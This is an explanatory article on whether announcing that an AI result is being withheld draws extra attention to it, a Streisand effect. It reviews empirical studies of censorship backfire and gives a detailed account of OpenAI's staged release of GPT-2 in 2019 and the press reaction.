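# Streisand effects when AI developers withhold or redact results

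## What would count as a Streisand effect when an AI result is withheld?

A Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to keep information from spreading makes it spread more than it would have otherwise. Most familiar examples involve lawsuits, takedown demands or government bans. In a variant involving AI, a developer announces that it has a result but withholds the result or the method, usually because it thinks other people could use it to do harm. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2, Google in March 2026 with a set of quantum circuits, and Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 with weaknesses in cryptography. Withholding the details may keep them from people who would misuse them, but announcing it also lets everyone know they exist. Whether the added attention outweighs the protection depends on what one measures and on what the developer would have done instead.

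The Streisand effect gets its name from a 2003 lawsuit over a photograph. Kenneth Adelman had photographed the California coast from a helicopter to record erosion, and one of the pictures on his website showed the singer Barbra Streisand's house in Malibu. She sued him for $50 million. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, including twice by her own lawyers, according to *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023), a post on the technology blog Techdirt. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report more than 420,000 downloads in the month of publicity that followed. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, coined the term in *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?* (2005), a post about a beach resort that had sent a legal threat to a website devoted to photographs of urinals.

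Withholding an AI result causes a Streisand effect only if the result spreads further than it would have without the secrecy, which is the demanding part of the definition. In *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Bradshaw (2020) distinguishes censorship that backfires from censorship that merely fails. If a developer hoped to withhold a result for five years and it gets out after one, the withholding fell short but may still have slowed the spread. Bradshaw also sets aside damage to the censor's reputation. People may mock a developer for hype without the withheld information spreading any further.

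### Censoring others and keeping one's own secret

Streisand wanted to remove a picture that someone else had already put online. Anyone who heard about the lawsuit could see the picture with a click, so attention easily led to more copies. A developer's unpublished result is on the developer's own machines, so curious readers can't find it by searching, and someone would have to recreate or steal it. Bradshaw classes this separately as counterproductive secrecy, in which an organisation makes people want its information by conspicuously keeping it secret. The essay's example is the number of people who try to hack the US National Security Agency.

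A Streisand effect also usually needs an opponent. Jansen and Martin treat it as the outcome of a contest in which the censor tries to hide or justify the act while the target exposes it and rallies support. Bradshaw likewise thinks a large backfire typically needs a determined opponent who knows how to use the media. Adelman had good reason to fight because Streisand sued him. A developer that withholds its own work has silenced nobody, so there may be no one to keep the story going unless outside critics take up the case.

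Bradshaw traces the ordinary Streisand effect to three properties of censorship: it is interesting in itself, it signals that the information is valuable, and it offends people. These properties do not apply equally well to withheld AI results.

The signal is the part of the Streisand effect that carries over best to withheld AI results. Bradshaw argues that it is stronger when observers already care about the censor, when the act is highly visible, and when the censor explains why the information matters. In February 2020 Apple tried to block a German book, *App Store Confidential*, saying it contained business secrets, and the book rose to number two on Amazon's German bestseller list. An AI developer sends much the same signal about its own work when it announces that it is withholding a result. Its competitors follow what it publishes, the statement is public, and calling a result "too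 dangerous to share" is also a claim that it works well. Readers may discount that claim as advertising, and a vague statement gives them less information.

*The Streisand effect* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017) models censorship as a signal in a formal game. A celebrity, the Star, knows whether a picture already in circulation is embarrassing or neutral, and decides whether to censor it. The audience sees that decision and chooses how hard to look for the picture. Censorship makes the picture harder to find but gives people a reason to search. If all the players are fully rational, the Star never censors a picture that people would have been unlikely to find while they believed it neutral. Censorship backfires when the Star only partly understands what censoring reveals, and censors even though this makes the audience more likely to find the picture.

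The game fits AI only loosely. The Star cannot censor unobserved, whereas a developer can withhold a result without telling anyone. The Star also wants only to keep the picture unseen, while a developer that announces it is withholding something may also want credit, or time for others to prepare defences, and may accept some extra attention in return.

Withheld AI results attract only part of the interest that censorship does, because much of the appeal of a censorship story lies in the conflict, and here there may be none. They can still attract notice if the withholding is unusual. By Bradshaw's account, people take more notice when someone suppresses a thing that nobody normally suppresses, and less when the act looks dull and routine. AI developers routinely leave out a great deal. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 language model releases.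 In 27 of them, the developer had published the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but little of what went into making them. None of the 27 met the audit's criteria for access to training code or for data that outsiders could replicate. Developers also don't reliably keep up the disclosures they once made. Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, Islam and Zaman counted 38 losses of previously adequate disclosure and 28 gains. Developers don't issue press statements about gaps like these, which give reporters little to write about.

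Offence is the part of the Streisand effect that applies least to a withheld AI result, because the developer isn't taking away something people already had. Still, some researchers regard openness as an obligation and may rebuild a withheld result to show that withholding it was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, attribute roughly that motive to two master's students who replicated GPT-2.

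### Attention hazard

A developer can also do harm by drawing attention to a withheld result, whether or not the result leaks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea without the details. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done, which is called existence information, also creates this risk.

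An attention hazard can exist even when the facts are already public, because the danger comes from drawing attention to them. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do damage and an adversary has to work out which are worth pursuing, so anyone who singles out the potent ones has done part of that work. He adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it.

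*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples, both taken from earlier accounts. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop its own. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a programme. Both examples depend on a reading of other people's motives, which is hard to establish. If the reading is right, openly expressed concern was enough to prompt these programmes, without anyone hiding anything. The paper also describes a case closer to censorship, in which a loud, late argument over whether scientists should have released a finding publicizes it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear.

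Streisand effects and attention hazards overlap, but the first is about how far information travels and the second about whether someone becomes better at doing harm. A million newspaper readers who learn that a company has an unreleased model may matter less than one capable group that changes its plans. Bradshaw gives the example of a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The national news ignored the suit, but the company's customers, who were divers, heard about it.

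### Three choices and four outcomes

A developer with a worrying result can publish it, withhold it without telling anyone (silent withholding), or withhold it and say so. Whether an announcement backfired depends on which of the other two choices it is compared with. Suppose a company announces that it has a method and will not release it, and a rival works the method out within six months. The rival might have needed two years, or might never have tried, if the company had said nothing, so the announcement seems to have backfired compared with silent withholding. But publishing would have given the rival the method immediately, so compared with publishing, withholding delayed the rival by up to six months.

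Silence is also an unreliable baseline for comparison, because it can fail. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a "super-injunction", a court order that barred the British press from reporting a parliamentary question about toxic waste or mentioning the order itself. *The Guardian* printed a statement that it could not report a question asked in Parliament. Jansen and Martin recount that Twitter users identified the company, the politician and the question overnight. An AI developer that relies on silence similarly depends on everyone who knows about the result to keep quiet, and if someone talks, the story becomes one about a cover-up.

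Other people may also find the result unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for knowledge that a would-be attacker would have acquired even without publication, whether by discovering it or by getting it from someone else. They argue that a researcher deciding whether to publish should disregard the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision the whole field ought to adopt. That may be good advice before the decision, but it doesn't help anyone judge afterwards what an announcement caused, because the first explanation to rule out is then that a rival was already close to the answer.

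"Backfired" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the press wrote about the result, that more people tried to replicate it (to produce it, or a close match, without the developer's help), that somebody succeeded sooner, or that somebody tried to break in and steal it. In Streisand's case, coverage and copying rose together because anyone could copy the photo. With an AI result, heavy coverage may produce no attempts if readers lack the skill or the hardware. Even many attempts may not lead to earlier success if the only group able to succeed was already working on it. And a single competitor working quietly can replicate the result in weeks without any press coverage.

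Some of the answers follow from logic before anyone collects data:

| Outcome | Announcing, compared with silence | Announcing, compared with publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Higher, unless the secret leaks | Could go either way |
| People trying to replicate | Probably higher, since more people know of a target | Could go either way: nobody has to rebuild what they can download, but publication invites follow-up work |
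| Time until others have the result | Probably shorter or unchanged | Longer, since publication hands it over at once |
| Attempts to steal the result | Possibly higher | The same or higher, since a published result leaves nothing to steal |

It would be informative if announcing that a result was withheld drew more coverage than publishing a comparable result. More coverage than silence would have drawn is to be expected. An announcement cannot let others get hold of the result sooner than publication would, so anyone who says that it sped up the spread must be comparing it with silence, and has to estimate how long the result would have stayed secret.

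### What a developer can hold back

How easily people who notice a withheld AI result can obtain it depends on which parts the developer kept back. A developer can release some parts of a result without the others, or publish a paper with particular parts removed (redaction).

A model's weights are a file that is very expensive to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. A developer can let people use the model through an online interface and still keep the file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls closed-weight release. For a group that knows how to train such a model, the obstacle to making its own is mostly money, and stealing the weights avoids that expense. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* applies this to unreleased models. It says that with training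 runs approaching $1 billion, a foreign adversary could find stealing far more attractive than building, and would need the newest internal model, before its release, to catch up with the leader.

Replacing missing code takes labour more than money. Shevlane and Dafoe note that skilled engineers can reconstruct code from a paper, so its absence mainly stops less skilled people. Data can be harder to reconstruct than it sounds, because a developer may name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source without saying which material it selected or how it transformed that material, as Islam and Zaman point out.

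According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), nobody can reconstruct a model from the weights, the code or the dataset alone, and even the fullest standard of disclosure does not guarantee identical weights. But most people who seek a withheld result need only a close match, and how close it has to be determines when the result counts as reproduced.

A method is hard to think of and easy to pass on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes such knowledge as scattered across code, documents, messages and human expertise, and some of it can escape in a brief conversation or from a screen that a visitor happens to see. Shevlane and Dafoe say that many groups could rebuild a model from a research paper, but very few outside the field could have had the original insight. A particular finding, such as the location of a flaw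 in a piece of software, can involve even less information. Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, and almost anyone can exploit some of them with ready-made attack code.

On their account, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. An announcement without details should help a more capable group, those who could make the discovery but had not thought it worth trying. For model weights that group is small, because publicity does not pay for a training run, and an announcement is more likely to attract people who want to steal the weights. For a method or a flaw, people often lack only an idea of where to look and confidence that the search will succeed, so even a bare announcement gives away part of the answer.

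## How often does suppression backfire where it has been measured?

Researchers have measured how audiences changed after governments blocked websites, school boards banned books and internet companies cut off forums. They found some clear backfires, but most were brief or limited to the few targets that got the most publicity, and some of the suppression worked. These studies cover censorship of other people's material rather than developers withholding information about their own work, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI.

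### Blocked websites

Nabi (2014), in *R̶e̶s̶i̶s̶t̶a̶n̶c̶e̶ censorship is futile*, sought to replace anecdotes about state censorship with data from Pakistan and Turkey. In Pakistan, Google searches for "Fitna", a controversial film whose trailer had appeared on YouTube in January 2008, spiked after the government blocked YouTube that February. In December 2013, a Twitter account called Haramzadeler began posting recordings and documents that implicated the Turkish government in corruption. Searches for the account's name peaked when the government blocked the audio site SoundCloud in January 2014. Daily views of one leaked recording, posted on YouTube in February 2014, spiked in March after Turkey blocked the site.

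None of this evidence separates the effect of the block from the effect of the scandal behind it. A leak that alarms a government enough to block a whole website would probably attract searches even without the block, and Nabi had no comparison group. In two other Pakistani cases, the upload and the block happened in the same week, and Nabi concedes that weekly search data can't show which one caused the interest.

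Nabi also argues that the blocks failed to reduce use of YouTube, which stayed among the 11 most visited sites in Pakistan and the top ten in Turkey, according to the web traffic company Alexa. But YouTube ranked lower during the bans. In Pakistan, it fell from fourth in 2011, before the long ban that began in September 2012, to between ninth and eleventh in 2013 and 2014. In Turkey, it ranked between fifth and eighth during the ban of 2008 to 2010, then third in the years after. There are only about a dozen snapshots for each country, but they suggest at least as strongly that blocking reduced YouTube's audience, while many other people got around it.

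China's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, allowed a better test. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) used location-tagged posts to identify people who still posted from mainland China after the block. These people had to be evading it, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad. In the paper's sample, the average number of people posting from the mainland each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% of users stayed. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China.

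When China blocked Instagram, people who installed a VPN to see it could also reach everything else the government had blocked. On the day of the block, the rate at which people in mainland China opened new Twitter accounts jumped by more than 600%. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages drew about 160,000 more views than in the week before, and over the next day interest rose in articles about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and China's leaders. The Wikipedia figures are weaker evidence than the Twitter accounts because they include readers outside China. The Hong Kong protests might have sent people to Twitter, but Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong itself.

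Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". People acquire a tool to keep up a habit, and the tool also gives them access to other censored material. They don't have to be angry or even curious about the censorship. Almost 80% of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers or people in sport. Only 1% of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users, but by their second day they resembled established users. Their interest in politics seems to have come after they gained access.

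Hobbs and Roberts say that the block did not cause a Streisand effect for Instagram, which lost about half its Chinese users and attracted no new ones. The information that spread was information the government had censored years earlier. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when censorship is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and evasion is unlikely to bring punishment. China had handled Google more gradually, slowing it for years before blocking it completely in 2014.

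The same data also show that a small obstacle can work well. Although using a VPN was legal at the time and not especially difficult, Hong Kong had roughly 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as mainland China before the Instagram block.

Removing censorship may not be enough to create interest in what was censored. In a field experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students in China access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporarily encouraging them to look did, and the change lasted after the encouragement stopped. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, concludes from this work that Chinese censorship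 succeeds partly by suppressing demand. This makes announcing that something has been withheld seem more consequential, because people then learn there is something worth looking for.

### Banned books

American book bans are easier to study, because school districts and libraries banned different titles at different times and left many comparable books alone. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses lending records for 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. It compares the change in borrowing of the 25 most frequently banned titles after each one's first ban with the change for 349 other books that had circulated about as much. Over the following six months, circulation of the banned books rose by about 12% relative to the others.

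The study of book bans provides the strongest evidence of a Streisand effect among these studies. Banned books and comparison books had followed similar circulation trends before the bans, and the increase remained after several changes to the comparison group. Circulation rose by 11.2% even in states without bans, and books with little visibility on Twitter showed no significant rise, so readers seem to have been responding to publicity. The whole increase came from books by lesser-known authors, apparently because the bans drew attention to books that most people had never heard of.

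However, the 12% applies to only 25 of the 468 banned books in the data. For the other 443, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues estimated an increase of about 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They focused on the 25 because those books received more news and social media coverage. Most of the others appeared only in mass bans of eight or more titles, where no single book stood out. Choosing the most-banned titles may also exaggerate the effect somewhat, since a book that becomes famous after its first ban is an easier target for the next one.

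In *Book bans in political context*, a second group of researchers (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) studied a wider set of bans from the 2021–2022 school year. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*, they report that the bans had little impact on state or national interest in the targeted books, as measured by Google searches and book sales. The two findings are compatible if a ban helps a book only when the ban becomes news.

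Both results leave open whether the bans worked locally. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not see lending at individual libraries, so children in a district that removed a book may have lost access to it while more people read it elsewhere. They also caution that their estimate comes from local bans and might not hold for a national one.

### A forum that lost half its users

Whether suppression appears to backfire can depend heavily on when someone measures the effect, as the Kiwi Farms case shows. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns. In August 2022, a Canadian trans activist they had targeted began campaigning for internet companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks meant to knock it offline, withdrew its service on 3 September, and other companies followed.

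*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) combined a complete record of the forum's public posts with search data and traffic estimates. Worldwide search interest rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision, and the forum's web addresses received about 50% more visits and 85% more visitors. This was a Streisand effect, and it lasted a few days.

The forum then went completely offline for a week in September and another in October. The campaigners had lost interest by the time it came back, but at the end of the year the forum's traffic, posts and active users were about half their earlier level. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members. Some discussion moved to the messaging service Telegram while the forum was down, but most returned afterwards.

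Vu and colleagues regard the campaign as a failure because it did not shut the forum down. Suppression increased the forum's audience in early September, but not during the rest of the year. The later decline was probably due more to the outages than to any loss of curiosity, so we can infer little from it about what publicity alone would have done.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Jansen and Martin point out that collections of Streisand effects have no control group. They contain attempts at censorship that failed spectacularly but omit the most successful ones, because nobody who might list them knows about them. In the book study, the increase was 12% for the 25 prominent titles but less than 2% for all 468, which shows how large the resulting error can be.

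Measuring how often suppression backfires requires a set of attempts chosen without regard to how they turned out. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016) comes closest, using a European rule that lets people ask search engines to stop showing certain links in searches for their names. Google tells the affected websites which links it has removed, and some British media outlets then republished the links. The paper identified the requesters in 80 cases and compared attention to each name in the two months before and after republication.

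Google had enough search data for only 22 of the 80 names. Interest rose for 10 and fell for 12. On Twitter, where the researchers could compare 44 names, mentions rose for 20 and fell for 24. We would expect about the same split if republication had no effect and attention drifted up or down. The average increase on Twitter was about ninefold, while the average decrease was a little over twofold, so a few people may have suffered a real backfire. The researchers note that random noise could also explain this difference, and that the effect might have been stronger if the outlets had published the names along with the links.

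Even this sample leaves out people whose links nobody republished, and their requests are the most likely to have worked. Withheld AI results are hard to count for the same reason. If a developer withholds a result silently, outsiders can't count the case unless someone discloses it. If the developer announces the withholding, people soon forget it unless someone reproduces the result or something else happens. A list of well-known cases can therefore show how backfires happen, but not how common they are.

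### What a developer gives up by announcing

To understand why some censorship does not backfire, Jansen and Martin examined cases in which it succeeded for years. They describe five tactics that censors use to limit outrage:

- covering up the censorship
- devaluing its target
- reinterpreting events, by lying, playing down the consequences, blaming others or framing the matter favourably
- using official channels, such as courts, to give an appearance of justice
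- intimidating or rewarding the people involved

Cover-up alone was sometimes enough. Soviet censors removed passages that conflicted with current ideology from the official edition of Lenin's "complete" works, and the public learned of it only when the archives opened after 1991. Once information leaks, censors need other tactics as well. American officials used all five to keep plots against Fidel Castro's government deniable for 15 years, dismissing the reporters who pursued the rumours as a lunatic fringe.

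A developer that announces it is withholding a result gives up any cover-up, but it also prevents critics from causing a scandal by revealing that the result exists. Devaluation is also mostly unavailable, because there is no silenced author to discredit and playing down the result would weaken the developer's reason for withholding it.

A developer can still frame the decision, and will normally present it as responsible caution, though critics may call it marketing. It can also use official channels by showing the result to a government agency or outside reviewers, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the company's word alone. Threats and rewards may keep employees and partners quiet, but they have little effect on an outsider who works out the result independently and doesn't depend on the developer.

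A developer's secrecy about its own work usually provokes less outrage than censorship does, so the main harm from revealing a cover-up is that other people learn there is something to find.

Platforms can also suppress material less conspicuously than by removing it. Buntain et al. (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, studied what happened when YouTube reduced its recommendations of harmful and misleading videos without deleting them. Sharing of such videos declined on other platforms too, while sharing of mainstream news rose relative to it. Buntain et al. warn that deleting popular videos could have backfired by letting their makers rally followers against censorship. This warning is a prediction, but the book data are consistent with it, since bans that drew little coverage had little effect on readership.

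### From finding a copy to rebuilding a result

Readers could still borrow a banned book from another library or reach Instagram through a VPN, but anyone who wants a withheld AI result has to rebuild or steal it. If about half of China's Instagram users gave up when they needed a VPN, only a tiny fraction of the people who read about a withheld model will try to train one. A sevenfold rise in searches, like the one for Kiwi Farms, would therefore be very weak evidence of the number of serious attempts.

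But the few people who try to rebuild a withheld AI result will tend to be those with the strongest motives, so we can't tell what they will do from average changes in an audience. Similarly, the people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests that they had more to lose.

The timing also differs, because curiosity about Kiwi Farms faded within days and a technical project can take months. A brief burst of news might start that work but probably won't sustain it.

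The gateway effect applies least to withheld results, because withholding a result that nobody has used doesn't interrupt anyone's habits. It would be more relevant if a developer withdrew a model that people already relied on. Some of them might learn to run a freely downloadable model instead, and then find that it also does things the developer had refused to allow.

The book study may be the most useful comparison. Publicity from bans increased borrowing of books by little-known authors but had no measurable effect for well-known ones, presumably because readers already knew about them. If AI researchers respond similarly, announcing that a result is being withheld will matter most to capable rivals who had not thought the result worth pursuing.

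## How much attention did OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 draw?

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019 made headlines in national newspapers and the technology press, and many of the stories were about the withholding rather than the research. Nobody seems to have counted the articles or compared them with coverage of similar models, so it is hard to say how much of the attention OpenAI would have received anyway. The case also differs from ordinary censorship because OpenAI wanted some of that attention. Its staff hoped to start a debate about how AI researchers publish risky work, and critics accused them of advertising.

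### What OpenAI released, and when

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), compared with 117 million for its predecessor, GPT, and 345 million for BERT, Google's 2018 language model. OpenAI used largely the same method as for GPT, but the bigger model wrote far more coherently. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a plausible news story about a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. In *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) admitted to being "pretty shocked" by the story after years of work on conversational programs that could barely produce a sensible sentence. GPT-2 also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water, and OpenAI usually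 needed a few tries to get a good sample.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, code for generating text with it, and a version with 117 million parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of three larger versions. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, but said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

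OpenAI set no date for releasing the rest, promising only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began calling the approach a staged release and published the next version.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the new release | Share of the largest version |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

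OpenAI's reasons for releasing larger versions of GPT-2 changed during 2019. In May it thought that many groups could already train something as good as the 345-million-parameter version. By August it had found several helpful applications and no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). But OpenAI also reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said that such results made it more cautious.

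In November, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little risk. By then, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway so that future developers could learn from a complete staged release.

### What the staff wanted

Shevlane interviewed several of the people involved for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered staff experimenting with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Colleagues advised against releasing the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Brexit and Miley Cyrus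 and sent samples to colleagues, who became more alarmed.

Cameron gave two further motives. One was that withholding the model would be "a symbolic thing". The staff expected AI to improve quickly and thought researchers would need new publication habits within about five years. They wanted to start practising while the stakes were low, even if it seemed like "a big joke". A second employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic.

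The other motive was competition over how people would talk about the technology. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related design for language models, and said its exciting potential applications included writing realistic, long articles. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google would soon release something similar without any warning, and Cameron recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this."

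Shevlane conducted the interviews between 2019 and 2021, after the backlash, when OpenAI's staff had reason to present the decision as principled. But an account invented to flatter OpenAI would probably have left out the symbolism and the wish to act before Google. If the account is accurate, attention was part of the plan, because a symbolic act affects other researchers only if they hear about it. Unlike Barbra Streisand, who wanted no one to look at her house, OpenAI wanted people to look at the problem of publishing dangerous research without being able to download the model.

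### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI told journalists about GPT-2 before it told most researchers. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, it emailed information to selected reporters under an embargo, a common practice in which reporters agree not to publish before a set time. It also let some reporters try the model, including the Axios reporters who wrote *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). This led to a cluster of stories on the day of the announcement.

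GPT-2 became known as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. In the *Independent*, Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the judgement to OpenAI. TechRadar's headline was *AI news writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. *Wired* used "Too Dangerous to Make Public", which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described as the magazine's interpretation of what OpenAI had said. Other headlines were much more alarming. The digital rights group EFF cited "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and Vincent (2019), in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, quoted one about an AI "so powerful it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity".

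OpenAI had expressed concern about large language models in general and doubt about its own decision, but the headlines presented this as a finding about GPT-2. They did not distort OpenAI's position much, since an organisation that withholds a program over malicious uses clearly thinks it might be dangerous. The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI's email, which mixed news about GPT-2 with a discussion of the ethics of releasing such models. Miles Brundage, a researcher on OpenAI's policy staff, accepted some of this criticism. He asked people to distinguish OpenAI's statements from those of others, but told Vincent that "we should have been more precise" about the difference between GPT-2 and the broader class of systems.

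Estimates of the amount of coverage are rough. The Next Web wrote of "dozens of news outlets" that had called the system too dangerous, without listing them, and MIT Technology Review said that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye". There seems to be no published count of articles and no study of search interest like those of Kiwi Farms or the Pakistani and Turkish website blocks. Even a good count would not show how the press would have treated the same model if OpenAI had released it.

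The label "too dangerous to release" stuck to GPT-2 even after OpenAI released the full model. The security company Sophos covered that release under the headline *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019). As late as April 2026, a user of the discussion site Hacker News reposted a 2019 *Slate* article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (surprisetalk, 2026), and a commenter put GPT-2 first in a list of things that OpenAI had overhyped. A staged release also gives reporters another chance to retell the story each time a larger version comes out.

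### Models that came without a warning

Comparisons with other language models of the period suggest that withholding a model was not enough to cause an uproar, though they can't show how much difference withholding made.

Google published BERT in full a few months before GPT-2, and according to EFF, BERT had already produced "massive waves" of further research by February 2019. An open release can therefore attract a lot of attention, mostly from people who want to use the model. But BERT is a poor guide to how the general press would have treated an open GPT-2, because it was much weaker at generating text, whereas a reporter could use GPT-2 to generate a fake news story and print the result.

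Grover is a closer match. In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published this GPT-2-style model, which they had designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. In their tests, people found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team held back the larger versions at first, but gave them to researchers who asked by email, and released the largest in September. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that the danger was in not releasing such models, because defenders need to study them. He had waited partly because an immediate release might "rub people the wrong way". Grover sounded more alarming than GPT-2, but its makers presented it as a defence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, later praised OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

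Some companies withheld models and said little about it. In August 2019 the chip company Nvidia described Megatron-LM, which had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Nvidia published the code but not the weights. Its paper was about how to divide the training of a huge model among many chips. Cameron told Shevlane that the company withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity after the reaction to GPT-2. Shevlane also found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had quietly decided not to release various models because of the risks, but he could not get interviews with the people who built them.

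None of these models provides a clean comparison. GPT-2 differed from them in the quality of its writing, the advance briefings and the connection with Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and whose name appeared in many of the headlines. It also came first, and Axios knew of no earlier case in which a major research organisation had cited safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. Later developers knew how the press had treated OpenAI, and some of them acted quietly as a result. The attention they drew was therefore partly a consequence of GPT-2 and can't serve as an independent baseline.

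The subject of the headlines is better evidence that the withholding mattered. The Next Web complained that few outlets had reported the research progress straightforwardly and that the story had immediately become the decision to withhold. If OpenAI had released everything, reporters could still have written about the unicorn sample and fake news, but not about a withheld model. The general press would probably have run fewer stories, though the available evidence doesn't allow even a rough estimate of how many fewer.

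### Was it a publicity stunt?

One day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter. Others suggested that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI", according to Lawfare.

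Some facts supported the critics. Journalists had used the large model while researchers could not, which one researcher, Matt Gardner, took as proof that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. Delip Rao, an expert in text generation, told Vincent that OpenAI had "primed" the press with its narrative and had done too little to prove that the model was dangerous. He doubted that it was, because people who spread fake news mostly copy and paste, and spam filters check more than writing quality. A critic quoted by Zeus News said OpenAI had a pattern of using its blog to draw outsize attention to immature work, often by playing up safety. OpenAI also stood to gain from publicity. Lowe pointed out that it could bring a nonprofit more donations, and Shevlane notes that OpenAI was raising capital in 2019 as it moved away from nonprofit status.

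All this shows that OpenAI sought coverage and could profit from it, but not that it withheld the model to get coverage. The simultaneous stories are especially weak evidence, because any embargoed announcement produces them.

Shevlane suggests why researchers would have suspected a stunt whatever OpenAI's motives were. To justify withholding a model, a developer has to say that it can do something risky that existing models can't. But AI researchers also earn credit for building things with new and powerful abilities, so they can easily read a claim of danger as a claim to a breakthrough. University researchers already resented company labs, which they thought were better at marketing and got more than their share of citations. Progress in the field also comes in small steps, so it is hard to say that one particular model is dangerous when earlier ones weren't.

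After GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to about 17.5, one researcher joked on Twitter, "So it's dangerous now". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The researcher was judging whether the score justified the attention, while OpenAI was worried about what people could do with the generated text.

Researchers also resented the effect on public opinion. Shevlane found that many avoid telling the public that AI is advancing quickly because they fear that exaggerated hopes will lead to disappointment and a loss of funding. When OpenAI took its warning to the newspapers, they felt it was risking the whole field's reputation.

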